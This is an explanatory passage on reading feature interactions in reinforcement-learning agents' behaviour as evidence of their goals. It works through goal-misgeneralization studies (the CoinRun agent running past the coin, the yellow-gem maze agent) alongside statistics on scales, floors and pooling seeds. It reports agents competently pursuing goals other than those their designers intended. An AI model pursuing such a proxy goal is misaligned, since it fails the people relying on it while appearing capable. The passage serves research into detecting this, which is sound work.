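# What an interaction between two crossed features implies about a reinforcement-learning agent's goal

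## What does it mean for two features to interact in an agent's behaviour?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program, called an agent, through reward. The agent receives an observation of its surroundings (often the pixels of a game screen), picks an action, and sometimes receives a number, the reward. Over millions of steps, the training algorithm makes actions followed by more reward more likely. An agent that starts out moving at random can learn to clear levels of a video game this way.

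Researchers want to predict what a trained agent will do in situations its training did not include. One approach is to take an object that the agent has learned to reach, change its features (colour, shape, position, number) and record whether the agent still goes to it. Two features interact, in the statistical sense, when the effect of one on the agent's behaviour depends on the other. For example, an agent might go to yellow objects only when they lie in one particular corner of a maze. An interaction is fairly easy to measure, but it is harder to work out what it implies about the agent's goal, because quite different kinds of agent could produce the same measurements.

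### Goal and reward

Researchers who run these tests use "goal" to mean the aim that best predicts the agent's competent behaviour. They infer it from what the agent does, and it need not match the reward from training. For example, "the agent is after yellow things" means that pursuing yellow things is the aim that best predicts what the agent does. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward the designers trained on, from the behavioural objective, which is the one the agent appears to optimise afterwards. The definition that Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give in *Goal Misgeneralization* does not require the agent to have an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue one.

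Attributing a goal to an agent is useful only when its behaviour is competent. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its observations upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which gives no reason to attribute a goal to it. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still steered skilfully around the obstacles and followed the partner, despite collecting negative reward. The goal of following the partner predicts this behaviour very well.

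Langosco and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a path τ through an environment. One is that an agent pursuing some reward function R produced it, and the other is that a fixed policy with no aim did (a policy is a rule that maps observations to actions). If the first explanation gives the path a higher probability, the behaviour counts as goal-directed, and Bayes' rule then spreads belief over the possible goals:

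η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R)

Here η(R) is the weight on R before seeing the path, and p(τ | R) is the probability of the path for an agent pursuing R. The method worked as intended in a small gridworld. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked efficiently to the wrong place was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Under this formula, if two goals give a path the same probability, watching that path cannot change their relative weight, however often the agent repeats it.

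### Why training can leave several goals open

Suppose the object that earns reward always has the same two features. For example, it is always a coin and always at the right-hand end of the level. Then "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward in every training episode, so reward alone cannot favour one over the other.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a formal version of this. Two objectives are ambiguous over a set of training situations if, in each situation, the same policies are optimal for both. Suppose an agent pursues the second objective optimally in every situation. Its behaviour in training is then optimal for both objectives, so a training process that selects only for success on the first may well return this agent. In a new situation where the best policies for the second objective are very poor by the standard of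 the first, the agent will competently pursue the second objective and fail at the first.

This proves that training can produce such an agent, but not how often it does. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn the unintended goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one, for instance because it relies on simpler features or because the agent encounters it more often than the reward itself. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that a proxy goal that encourages similar, though not necessarily identical, behaviour in training can survive when training approximately maximises average reward. Training that minimises the largest shortfall from the best achievable reward rules this out in theory, but current methods do not always find the policies that the theory describes.

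### The coin and the yellow line

The standard demonstrations date from 2022 and involve small networks playing simplified arcade games. In the first, Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, where the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent was as capable as before but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

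The coin had some effect on the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that ignored the coin would miss it, and the agent missed it somewhat less often. When they placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often. They also tested whether the agent's goal was to reach the end wall. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept moving right. "Move right" therefore predicts its behaviour better than "move to the wall".

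In the second demonstration, an agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. Position was uninformative this time, but colour and shape always occurred together. At test, the yellow line was replaced with two new objects, a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, a count that excludes those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The usual summary is that the agent had learned to pursue colour over shape.

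Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) complicate that summary in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that shrinking the image to the agent's resolution made lines vanish about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time, so the earlier comparison somewhat favoured the gem. The preference for the gem persisted in a simpler maze without this flaw, but not in every agent. They trained 100 agents with identical settings apart from the seed, the random starting point of a training run, and several showed no preference. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. Their explanation is that a screen makes yellow out of red and green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either colour channel, and which one it learns to use is arbitrary. The same training was therefore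 compatible with more than one goal, and changing the seed was enough to change which one an agent learned.

### Setting features against each other, and crossing them

The yellow-gem test makes the agent choose between a yellow gem, which has the trained colour but the wrong shape, and a red line, which has the trained shape but the wrong colour. This is a good way to find out which feature influences the agent's choice more, but it cannot reveal an interaction because it leaves out two of the four possible objects, the yellow line and the red gem.

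Two imaginary agents are each offered one object at a time, with an exit as the alternative. Both go to a yellow gem in 50% of episodes, to a red line in 10% and to a red gem in 5%. The first agent goes to a yellow line in 55% of episodes and the second in 95%. For the first agent, changing an object from red to yellow adds 45 percentage points whatever its shape. For the second, the same change adds 45 points for a gem and 85 for a line, so the effect of colour depends on shape. A test that contains only the yellow gem and the red line cannot distinguish these agents. Their behaviour in training doesn't distinguish them either, because both reached the yellow line when nothing else was on offer.

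The remedy is a crossed design, which tests every level of one feature with every level of the other. Each combination is called a cell. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, trace such designs to agricultural experiments of the 1930s and 1940s. Crossed designs are now routine in many fields but less common in research on agents' goals. In one CoinRun test, Langosco and colleagues crossed whether a coin was visible with how far along the level the agent had got. They measured the output of the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward during training. Its estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage, so there was no sign of an interaction. This does not settle what the agent itself would do, because its behaviour does not always match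 the critic's estimates. In the permeable-wall test, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent walked through it.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a properly crossed test of behaviour. They combined four colours with six shapes to get 24 objects, placed each of the 276 possible pairs in mazes, and ran 100 episodes per pair for each agent. They recorded how often the agent reached each object first, and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. They converted these choices into a score for each object, then measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging the scores of all the objects with that feature. Shape tended to matter more than colour, although the yellow gem result had suggested the opposite. They trained each agent from a single seed, which is a reason for caution about any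 one agent's results, given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

### The worked table

An object's choice rate is the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches it before any alternative. This includes episodes in which the agent reaches the object by accident. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek hid an invisible object in a maze, their agent stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to something else. So a low choice rate doesn't prove that the object attracts the agent.

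Now take an invented agent. Training always placed a yellow object in one corner of a maze and gave a reward for reaching it. The test scenes contain one object, either yellow or red, lying either in that corner or elsewhere, and there is always a plain exit that the agent can take instead. These are the choice rates for the object:

| | In the corner | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | p11 = 0.90 | p10 = 0.10 |
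| Red | p01 = 0.10 | p00 = 0.10 |

The first subscript stands for colour (1 for yellow) and the second for position (1 for the corner).

A feature's main effect is the change in choice rate when that feature changes, averaged over the levels of the other feature. Yellow objects have an average choice rate of (0.90 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.50 and red objects have one of (0.10 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.10, so the main effect of colour is 0.40. The main effect of position is also 0.40, because the average choice rate is 0.50 in the corner and 0.10 elsewhere.

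Reporting only these two numbers would give a false picture of the agent. Yellow adds 80 points in the corner and nothing anywhere else, but the numbers suggest that yellow and the corner each add 40 points, a difference that no single comparison in the table shows. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, give a similar medical example. In one study, heavy coffee drinking was associated with a much lower risk of Parkinson's disease in men but not in women, and they call an average over the two sexes meaningless.

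The interaction contrast captures what the main effects miss. It is the effect of one feature at one level of the other, minus its effect at the other level:

(p11 − p10) − (p01 − p00) = (0.90 − 0.10) − (0.10 − 0.10) = 0.80

The first bracket is the effect of position on a yellow object, and the second is its effect on a red one. If the two effects were equal, the contrast would be zero. The formula also rearranges to p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, the form used in *Interaction 2023* (2023), a set of lecture notes on disease risk. In this form, it is the effect of both features together minus the sum of their separate effects. In the worked table, each feature alone adds nothing to the baseline of 0.10, and the two together add 0.80.

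The rearranged form gives (0.90 − 0.10) − (0.10 − 0.10) = 0.80 whether we start from position or colour. We therefore cannot tell from the contrast whether position changes the effect of colour or colour changes the effect of position, even though those sound like different claims about an agent.

Conventions differ on whether to halve the interaction. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines it as the difference between two conditional effects, which gives 0.80. Dasgupta and colleagues divide that difference by two, which gives 0.40, the same size as each main effect. With the halved version, any table in which one cell differs from the other three, which are equal, gives two main effects and an interaction of the same size, though their signs depend on which cell differs. A reader comparing published numbers needs to know which convention and which scale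 the researchers used, since a contrast on something other than the choice rate can come out differently.

With 100 episodes in each cell, the standard error of the contrast would be about 0.06, so chance is not a major concern with numbers like these. But that figure covers only random variation between test episodes, and training with another seed could produce an agent with a different table.

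### Four readings of the same table

Berrington de González and Cox regard the word "interaction" as somewhat unfortunate. It means that separate effects do not add up, and it carries no necessary implication that two things act on each other in the body, or in this case in the agent. The 0.80 is a fact about the table. At least four accounts of the agent would fit it:

- The agent may have a conjunctive goal, which only the combination satisfies: a yellow object in the corner. On this reading neither yellow nor the corner has any value for it alone.
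- The agent may have a context-dependent goal, one that changes with a feature of the situation. When the object lies in the corner the agent is after yellow things, and when it lies anywhere else the agent is after something different, such as the exit.
- The agent may suffer from a binding failure, meaning that it registers "yellow" and "something in the corner" without representing that both belong to the same object. With only one object in the scene, both attributes are present in just one of the four cells, so the agent's choices look the same as if it had bound them correctly.
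- The agent may have two separate drives, one towards yellow things and one towards the corner. When the object is yellow and in the corner they lead to the same place, and when only one of the two features is present they may pull apart or be too weak to beat the exit.

More observations of the same four cells will not show which of the four readings is correct, but the readings do predict different behaviour in other scenes, such as one with a yellow object elsewhere and a red one in the corner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) explains that many combinations of a reward and a way of acting on it can typically explain the same behaviour, and that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to recover the true one. Even a correct inference would have limits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent acts on an internal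 model of its world and derives bounds on how it will behave in a new environment, which it presents as a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone.

### Shape crossed with number

Colour and position both belong to a single object, but a feature such as number belongs to a group. In a second example, each scene again has a plain exit, along with either one or four items that are all diamonds or all rings. Training always rewarded the agent for reaching four diamonds. Crossing shape with number again gives four cells, and the contrast is calculated the same way, as the effect of having four items instead of one when they are diamonds, minus that effect when they are rings. Unlike shape, number has a natural order, and it can take values between one and four or above four. Langosco and colleagues also varied numbers, in a game with keys and chests, but did not cross them with shape.

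## Could the interaction come from how behaviour was measured?

The contrast of 0.80 in the worked table is a difference between choice rates, and a choice rate is only an indirect measure of how much an agent values an object. The rate also depends on how attractive the exit is, how hard the maze is, how long an episode lasts and how often the agent bumps into things by accident. So an agent that values yellow and the corner separately, and places no extra value on the combination, can still show an interaction in its choice rates.

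### An agent that only adds

Suppose an agent's value for an object is a simple sum: a base amount, plus something for being yellow, plus something for lying in the corner. The agent then chooses between the object and the exit. In the usual model of such a choice, the probability p of going to the object satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = value of the object − value of the exit

The left-hand side is the log-odds. A choice rate of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.10, and a rate of 0.50 means log-odds of zero. Let a red object outside the corner be worth 0.75 less than the exit, and let yellow and the corner add 1.85 each. The log-odds are then −0.75 with neither feature, 1.10 with one and 2.95 with both, which gives these choice rates:

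| | In the corner | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Red | 0.75 | 0.32 |

The corner adds 1.85 to the value whether the object is yellow or red. It raises the rate by 20 points for a yellow object and 43 for a red one, so the interaction contrast is (0.95 − 0.75) − (0.75 − 0.32) = −0.23. The rates differ because a yellow object elsewhere already has a rate of 0.75, which leaves only 25 points to gain. The negative contrast therefore doesn't show that the corner matters less to the agent when the object is yellow. In log-odds the contrast is −0.01, which comes from rounding.

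In the original worked table, by contrast, the interaction remains in log-odds. The rates of 0.90 and 0.10 have log-odds of 2.20 and −2.20, so the contrast is (2.20 + 2.20) − (−2.20 + 2.20) = 4.4. Moving a yellow object into the corner multiplies the odds of choosing it by 81, while moving a red one there does not change its odds.

Taking the logarithm of the rate itself gives another common scale, on which effects add up if each feature multiplies the rate by a fixed factor. The three scales compare as follows:

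| Agent | Contrast in rates | Contrast in log rates | Contrast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two values (0.95, 0.75, 0.75, 0.32) | −0.23 | −0.62 | −0.01 |
| Worked table (0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.80 | 2.20 | 4.39 |

Medical researchers often treat the log-probability and log-odds scales as interchangeable. This works for rare diseases because p and p / (1 − p) are nearly equal when p is small. *Measuring and estimating interaction between exposures on dichotomous outcome of a population* (2015) states that the approximation is poor when the outcome is common. It therefore doesn't work for an agent that reaches an object in most episodes.

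### Removable and crossover interactions

Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome scale makes the effects additive. The −0.23 interaction above is removable because it disappears on the log-odds scale.

Berrington de González and Cox's main example is a study of lung cancer in Stockholm, which reports each group's risk relative to people who neither smoked nor had asbestos exposure. The relative risk was 21.7 for smokers without asbestos exposure, 10.2 for exposed non-smokers, and 43.1 for exposed smokers. If the two effects added, the last figure would be 21.7 + 10.2 − 1 = 30.9, subtracting 1 because both numbers include the baseline risk. If they multiplied, it would be 221.3. The observed 43.1 was significantly below the multiplicative figure, and its excess over the additive one was within the range of chance. The effects therefore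 look independent on the additive scale but look as if they work against each other on the multiplicative scale. Berrington de González and Cox see no way to choose between these interpretations, because biological evidence for one scale is rarely available.

The researchers did have a practical reason to prefer one scale, however, because they wanted to know whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. If the effects add, smoking raises risk by about the same absolute amount whether or not a person has been exposed, so a special programme looks unnecessary.

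Two factors that both raise a risk can't be additive on both scales. If their separate relative risks are a and b, the multiplicative prediction exceeds the additive one by

ab − (a + b − 1) = (a − 1)(b − 1)

which is positive whenever a and b are both above 1. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves the general version, in which multiplicative effects are always more than additive and additive effects always less than multiplicative. Reporting "no interaction" without naming the scale is therefore close to meaningless. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* adds that a transformation can create an interaction as well as remove one.

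In a crossover interaction, the effect of one feature changes sign depending on the other feature. No change of scale can remove this, because any sensible transformation preserves order, so an effect that is positive on one scale is positive on all of them. Berrington de González and Cox cite a type of hormone replacement therapy that was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight (a relative risk of 1.54) and a lower risk in obese women (0.67). The equivalent for an agent would be if yellow raised the choice rate in the corner and lowered it elsewhere.

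A quick check for a four-cell table is to compare the size of the interaction with the main effects. The subtitle of *Buy three but get only two* states that the smallest effect in such a design is always uninterpretable. This rule applies to the interaction after it is halved. In the adding agent's table, the halved interaction is about 0.12 in size and each main effect is about 0.32, so the interaction is removable. According to *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011), such interactions in psychology do not allow unambiguous conclusions about the underlying processes.

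The worked table is exactly on the boundary between interactions that a change of scale can remove and those it cannot, because its halved interaction and both main effects are all 0.40. No strictly increasing function f can remove the interaction, since f(0.90) − f(0.10) would have to equal f(0.10) − f(0.10), which is zero. But this result depends on the three low cells being exactly equal. If the rates were 0.90, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.10, the interaction would disappear on a scale where the step from 0.10 to 0.12 is as large as the step from 0.12 to 0.90. Berrington de González and Cox warn against using a scale that nobody can interpret just to make the effects additive. They also warn against accepting only crossovers as real, which would mean overlooking many important interactions.

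They also describe a useful alternative, borrowed from genetics, to testing only for a departure from additivity. A researcher can fit a model in which one cell is high and the other three share a single value, test the additive model separately, and see whether the data are consistent with one, both or neither. This suits the worked table well. Whether three rates are equal does not depend on the scale, so the one-high-cell model avoids the dispute about scales, although the additive model does not. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) addresses how to test whether an interaction can be removed by some order-preserving change of scale.

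### Which scale suits an agent's choices

The main argument for log-odds is that values add up on this scale in the standard theory of choice. *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments* (Egami and Imai, 2019) explains why. A person choosing between two options compares their values, each of which includes some random error. If the errors follow the Type I extreme value distribution, the result is the conditional logit model, in which log-odds equal the difference in value. *Quantifying and estimating additive measures of interaction from case-control data* (2017) gives a statistical argument, noting that log-odds are the canonical scale for regression on yes-or-no outcomes and that the estimates are easy to read as multipliers of the odds. Reinforcement-learning networks also usually turn scores for the available actions into probabilities with the softmax function, which extends the same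 formula to many options.

These arguments don't show that log-odds is the true scale. The statistical argument is only that log-odds are convenient. The argument from choice theory depends on an assumption about errors, and a different assumption gives a different curve. The softmax function also applies to single moves, whereas the choice rate measures how often an agent reaches an object after many moves, and this can make a large difference. Suppose that reaching the object requires the right turn at three junctions in a row, that a single wrong turn leads to the exit, and that at each junction the agent makes the right turn with the adding agent's probabilities of 0.95, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.32. Its choice rates are the cubes of these numbers, which are 0.86, 0.42, 0.42 and 0.03. The contrast in log-odds is then −0.96, although there is no interaction in log-odds at any single junction, while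 the contrast in rates is only 0.05.

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) argues that a response probability is interesting only insofar as it reflects something underneath, so a researcher has to specify how the two are related before an interaction in probabilities can mean much. Loftus was writing about human memory, but the argument also applies to an agent, whose values are just as hidden. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) instead favours plain probabilities. It treats an interaction in a linear model of the probability as direct evidence that effects do not add, and an interaction in a logistic model as direct evidence only that they do not multiply.

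The best scale depends on the question. Rates are better for predicting how often an agent will do something in deployment, since a jump from 10% to 90% has the same practical consequences whatever produced it. Log-odds are a reasonable starting point for inferring what the agent values, and that choice can be tested. If the model holds, making the exit more attractive lowers all four log-odds equally, so their contrast stays the same. If the contrast changes, log-odds are the wrong scale for that agent and maze. Papers should report all four rates so that readers can compute the contrast on whichever scale they prefer.

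### Floors, ceilings and accidents

Rates cannot go below 0 or above 1, and accidents usually keep them from getting even that low. If an agent touches the object by accident in a share g of episodes whatever it is pursuing, the observed rate is

observed rate = g + (1 − g) × p

where p is the rate at which it would choose the object deliberately. In rates, a constant g shrinks the interaction contrast by the factor 1 − g but does not change its sign. In log-odds it can produce an interaction from nothing. With g at 0.20, roughly what Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured with an invisible object, the adding agent's rates become 0.96, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.456. The contrast in log-odds goes from about zero to 0.23.

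A floor can produce the entire interaction. For example, an agent might value yellow and the corner separately, each worth 8 in log-odds, and also find the exit attractive, so that the log-odds are −13.9 with neither feature, −5.9 with one and 2.1 with both. If accidental contact also occurs in 10% of episodes, the observed rates to two decimal places are 0.90 with both features and 0.10 in the other three cells, as in the worked table. This agent places no special value on the combination. One feature alone is not enough to outweigh the exit, and the accidents hide the difference between having one feature and having neither. The contrast of 4.4 therefore counts against simple addition only if the low cells are not at a floor. A ceiling has the opposite effect, because if either feature alone is more than enough to outweigh the exit, the three cells with at least one feature bunch together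 at the top.

Psychologists run into the same problem with memory tests. In *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, 9 of the 20 participants in the group with the fewest repetitions scored zero after a week, and the paper acknowledges that this floor may have hidden faster forgetting. To guard against a floor, *The fate of visual long term memories for images across weeks* repeats its analysis using only the condition most favourable to memory, and still finds the interaction between image type and delay.

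With an agent, the researcher can raise the rates above the floor by making the exit less attractive. If the exit in the last example were worth 6 less, the adding agent would go to objects with one feature in about 57% of episodes, and would still go to objects with neither only by accident. An agent that cares only about the combination would treat objects with one feature the same as objects with neither, whatever the exit was worth.

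Log-odds need particular care when rates are near 0 or 1. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, more than yellow did for the first adding agent, but it is a difference of less than one episode in a hundred. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite log-odds.

### Unfinished episodes and unequal mazes

Some episodes end before the agent reaches any object, and whether there is an interaction can depend on how researchers count them. Suppose an agent, when it reaches anything, goes to a yellow object 80% of the time and a red one 40% of the time, wherever the object lies. When the object is outside the corner, it is so far away that half the episodes run out of time. The choice rate counts every episode, so it is 0.80 for yellow and 0.40 for red in the corner, and 0.40 and 0.20 elsewhere, which gives a contrast of 0.20. Dropping the unfinished episodes gives a contrast of zero.

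Dropping unfinished episodes isn't always right, though. An agent that isn't seeking a red object may wander until the time limit, in which case the unfinished episodes are evidence about its goal. The safest approach is to report three numbers per cell, which are how often the agent reached the object, how often it took the exit and how often it did neither. Brown and Young recorded the equivalent for their pairs of objects.

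Differences in difficulty between mazes cause a similar problem. If the scenes with a yellow object in the corner happen to use easier mazes than the other scenes, the score in that cell rises and an interaction appears. Using the same layouts in every cell, as far as possible, avoids this. It is easy to change an object's colour without altering anything else in the maze. Moving the object changes the route to it, but the change is the same for both colours if they appear in the same places.

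Even with matched layouts, averaging over mazes can create an interaction in log-odds that no single maze contains. Suppose that each feature adds exactly 2 to the log-odds in every maze. In half of the mazes an object with neither feature starts at 0, and in the other half, where the exit is right next to the agent, it starts at −6. Averaged over all mazes, the rates are 0.55 with both features, 0.45 with one and 0.25 with neither, which gives an interaction of −0.48 in log-odds. A model that gives each maze its own starting level avoids this.

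When a test uses two objects, their arrangement also matters. In surveys that ask people to choose between two described options, reversing the order of the options may change the choice, according to *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022). For an agent in a maze, the order corresponds to which object is on which side, so a fair test presents each pair in both arrangements.

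### The choice of baseline

In a table of four cells, the size of the interaction contrast does not depend on which level counts as the baseline, but the main effects that regression software prints do. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* explains why. If a regression codes each feature as 0 or 1, the coefficient for colour is the effect of colour when the other feature is at 0. In the worked table, that effect is 0 if "elsewhere" is coded as 0 and 0.80 if "corner" is. Coding the levels as −1 and +1 and doubling the coefficient gives the equal-weight average of these two effects, 0.40. All three numbers describe the same agent, so anyone who reports "the effect of colour" has to say which one they mean. The interaction coefficient has a size of 0.80 under either 0/1 coding, though swapping the levels of one feature flips its sign.

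With more than two levels, the interactions depend on the baseline too. Add orange to the worked example:

| | In the corner | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Orange | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Red | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The conventional interaction for a cell takes its difference from one baseline cell and subtracts the effect of each feature with the other held at its baseline level. Any cell that shares a level with the baseline therefore has an interaction of zero. With "red, elsewhere" as the baseline, yellow in the corner has an interaction of 0.80 and orange elsewhere has 0. With "yellow, in the corner" as the baseline, yellow in the corner has 0 and orange elsewhere has 0.40. The choice of baseline changes which cell has the larger interaction, even though the agent and the data are the same.

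Egami and Imai developed the average marginal interaction effect to solve this. It is the effect of the whole combination relative to the baseline cell, minus the average effect of each feature, where the average runs over all levels of the other feature. When every level has equal weight, it can be calculated by giving each cell a number equal to its rate minus its row average and its column average, plus the overall average. Yellow in the corner gets 0.90 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.20, and orange elsewhere gets 0.10 − 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.30 = 0. The effect is the difference between two cells' numbers, here 0.20, and it stays the same whichever cell serves as the baseline.

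Egami and Imai applied the method to a survey experiment in Uganda, in which 547 respondents chose between hypothetical presidential candidates. The original analysis found that voters favoured candidates of their own ethnicity only if those candidates had a good record, and the new method also found a clear interaction between ethnicity and record. The candidates' record had seven levels and no natural baseline. The same problem arises with Brown and Young's objects, because no colour or shape is an obvious baseline.

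The method's results depend on how much weight each level gets, so weighting colours equally can give different results from weighting them by how often the agent will meet them. The method is also a poor fit for a two-by-two table with equal weights, because the interaction effect it gives between diagonally opposite cells is always zero. In the original worked table, for example, the combined effect of yellow in the corner against red elsewhere is 0.80, and the two average effects are 0.40 each, so the interaction effect is zero. The plain interaction contrast is the better summary of four cells.

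### Pooling agents from different seeds

Researchers often average the results of agents trained from different seeds. This is sound if the agents have the same goal, but, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, they may not. Take two agents from the same training setup, one that goes to an object only if it has both features and another that accepts either:

| Agent | Both features | Yellow only | Corner only | Neither | Contrast |
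|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Accepts either | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |

The averaged table has no interaction in rates or log-odds. It looks like the table of a typical agent that adds two values, but neither agent does that. The main effects don't reveal this, because they are 0.40 for both agents and for the average.

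*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) shows why the cancellation is exact. The paper expresses "both" and "either" as sums of a constant, a main effect of 0.5 for each feature, and a weight times an interaction term that is +1 when exactly one feature is present and −1 otherwise. The weight is −0.25 for "both" and +0.25 for "either", so the interactions cancel in a group with equal numbers of the two kinds of agent, leaving only main effects.

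If half of the agents care only about colour (0.90, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10) and half only about position (0.90, 0.10, 0.90, 0.10), the average is also 0.90, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.10. So a pooled table without an interaction could come from agents that all add two values, a mix of "both" and "either" agents, or a mix of agents that each ignore one feature.

When behaviour is measured in rates, the interaction in the pooled data is always the average of the individual agents' interactions, so pooling can hide interactions but cannot create one that no agent has. In log-odds, pooling can create one, by the same arithmetic as with the easy and hard mazes. Berrington de González and Cox describe a related effect in genetics, where mixing people from different ethnic groups can make two traits appear linked when they are independent within every group.

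The remedy is to compute the contrast for each agent separately and report the whole spread, which distinguishes contrasts of +0.80 and −0.80 from two contrasts near zero with the same mean. This works when a researcher can run hundreds of episodes per agent in every cell. It may not be feasible with many features and few episodes per combination, and a mixture model can help in that case. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (Goplerud, Imai and Pashley, 2022) presents a mixture model that sorts survey respondents into groups with similar patterns of effects, including interactions. The data came from 1,407 American adults who each judged five pairs of immigrant profiles, out of more than 1.4 million possible profiles. On average, country of origin had little effect except for Iraq, but the model identified a group with relatively high prejudice that appears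 to discriminate against immigrants from non-European countries. Applied to agents, the same approach would group seeds by what they respond to, without the researcher having to guess the groups in advance.

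## Does the agent want the combination of the two features?

If the interaction remains after a researcher has ruled out floor effects, mismatched mazes and pooling across seeds, the most obvious explanation is a conjunctive goal, which only a yellow object in the corner satisfies. To test for such a goal, the researcher needs to state exactly how it differs from valuing the two features separately.

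### Three parts of an object's value

Let x be 1 when the object is yellow and 0 when it isn't, and let y be 1 when it lies in the corner and 0 when it doesn't. Relative to an object with neither feature, the object's value to the agent is

value = a·x + b·y + d·x·y

Here a is the value of yellow alone, b is the value of the corner alone, and d is an extra amount added only when the object has both features. The values in the four cells of the table are then 0, a, b and a + b + d. Any four-cell table fits this formula, so using it does not assume a theory of the agent.

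An agent that values the features separately has d = 0. An agent with a conjunctive goal has a = b = 0 and d > 0. Many cases fall in between, such as an agent with a = b = d = 2, which values each feature and places extra value on having both.

In log-odds the interaction contrast is (a + b + d) − a − b = d, which does not depend on a or b. An agent with a = b = 5 and d = 1 has a positive contrast, but it values a yellow object in the corner mostly for the separate features. The case for a conjunctive goal therefore requires both a positive contrast and evidence that partial matches are worth nothing to the agent. In the worked table d is 4.4 and a and b are both 0, which fits a conjunctive goal as long as the three low cells are not at a floor.

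### Why one training object fits both

In training, x and y were both 1 in every episode, so the reward could influence only the sum a + b + d. An agent with (a, b, d) = (3, 3, 0) and an agent with (0, 0, 6) both value the training object at 6.

Training may well produce neither of these. Suppose a very simple learner values an object by exactly the formula above and adjusts the three numbers in whatever direction increases reward. The numbers contribute equally to the value of the training object, so they receive equal updates. Starting from zero, the learner ends up with (2, 2, 2), and a partial match is worth a third of a full match. If it adjusts one number faster than the others, that number ends up as a larger share of the total. In this model, a purely conjunctive goal requires a learner that learns the combination much faster than either feature.

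A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, gives a different reason to think conjunctive goals are less likely. It compares two goals that fit training in CoinRun, "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level" and "go to the end of the level". It suggests that the second takes fewer of the network's parameters to specify, so more settings of the remaining parameters produce it and training is more likely to find it. The post presents this as a guess, and nobody had tested it at the time. One reply suggested that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more. The combination also may not always be the more complex option. For a network that processes images, a single detector for a yellow diagonal line might be no harder to learn than separate detectors for yellow and for lines.

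Adding unrewarded partial matches to training would not force the agent to value the combination itself either. Suppose the agent also meets yellow objects elsewhere and red objects in the corner, and gets no reward for reaching them. An agent with a = b = 3 and d = 0 can still make every choice correctly if the exit is worth 4.5, because the full match is worth 6 and each partial match only 3.

### The same dispute in animal learning

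Psychologists who study conditioning have argued about this question for decades. In Pavlovian conditioning, a neutral cue such as a tone comes before something that matters to the animal, such as food, and the animal starts to respond to the cue. If a tone and a light always come together before the food, the animal could learn about each cue separately or about the pair. In elemental theories, each cue forms its own association, and the response depends on the sum of these associations. In configural theories, the whole pattern forms a single association.

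The most influential elemental theory is that of Rescorla and Wagner (1972). Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, give its learning rule for a cue on one trial:

change in V = α · β · (λ − V_total)

V is the strength of the cue's association with the outcome, and V_total is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. λ is the most strength the outcome can support. α and β are learning rates between 0 and 1, where α depends on how noticeable the cue is and β depends on the outcome. Learning stops when the total reaches λ, so two equally noticeable cues trained together end up with λ/2 each. The rule also explains blocking. Kamin (1969) taught rats that one cue signalled a shock and then added a second cue alongside it. The rats learned very little about the second cue because the total was already close to λ.

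Pearce (1987) proposed the best-known configural theory. The whole pattern gains a single strength, and a new pattern produces a response in proportion to its similarity to the old one:

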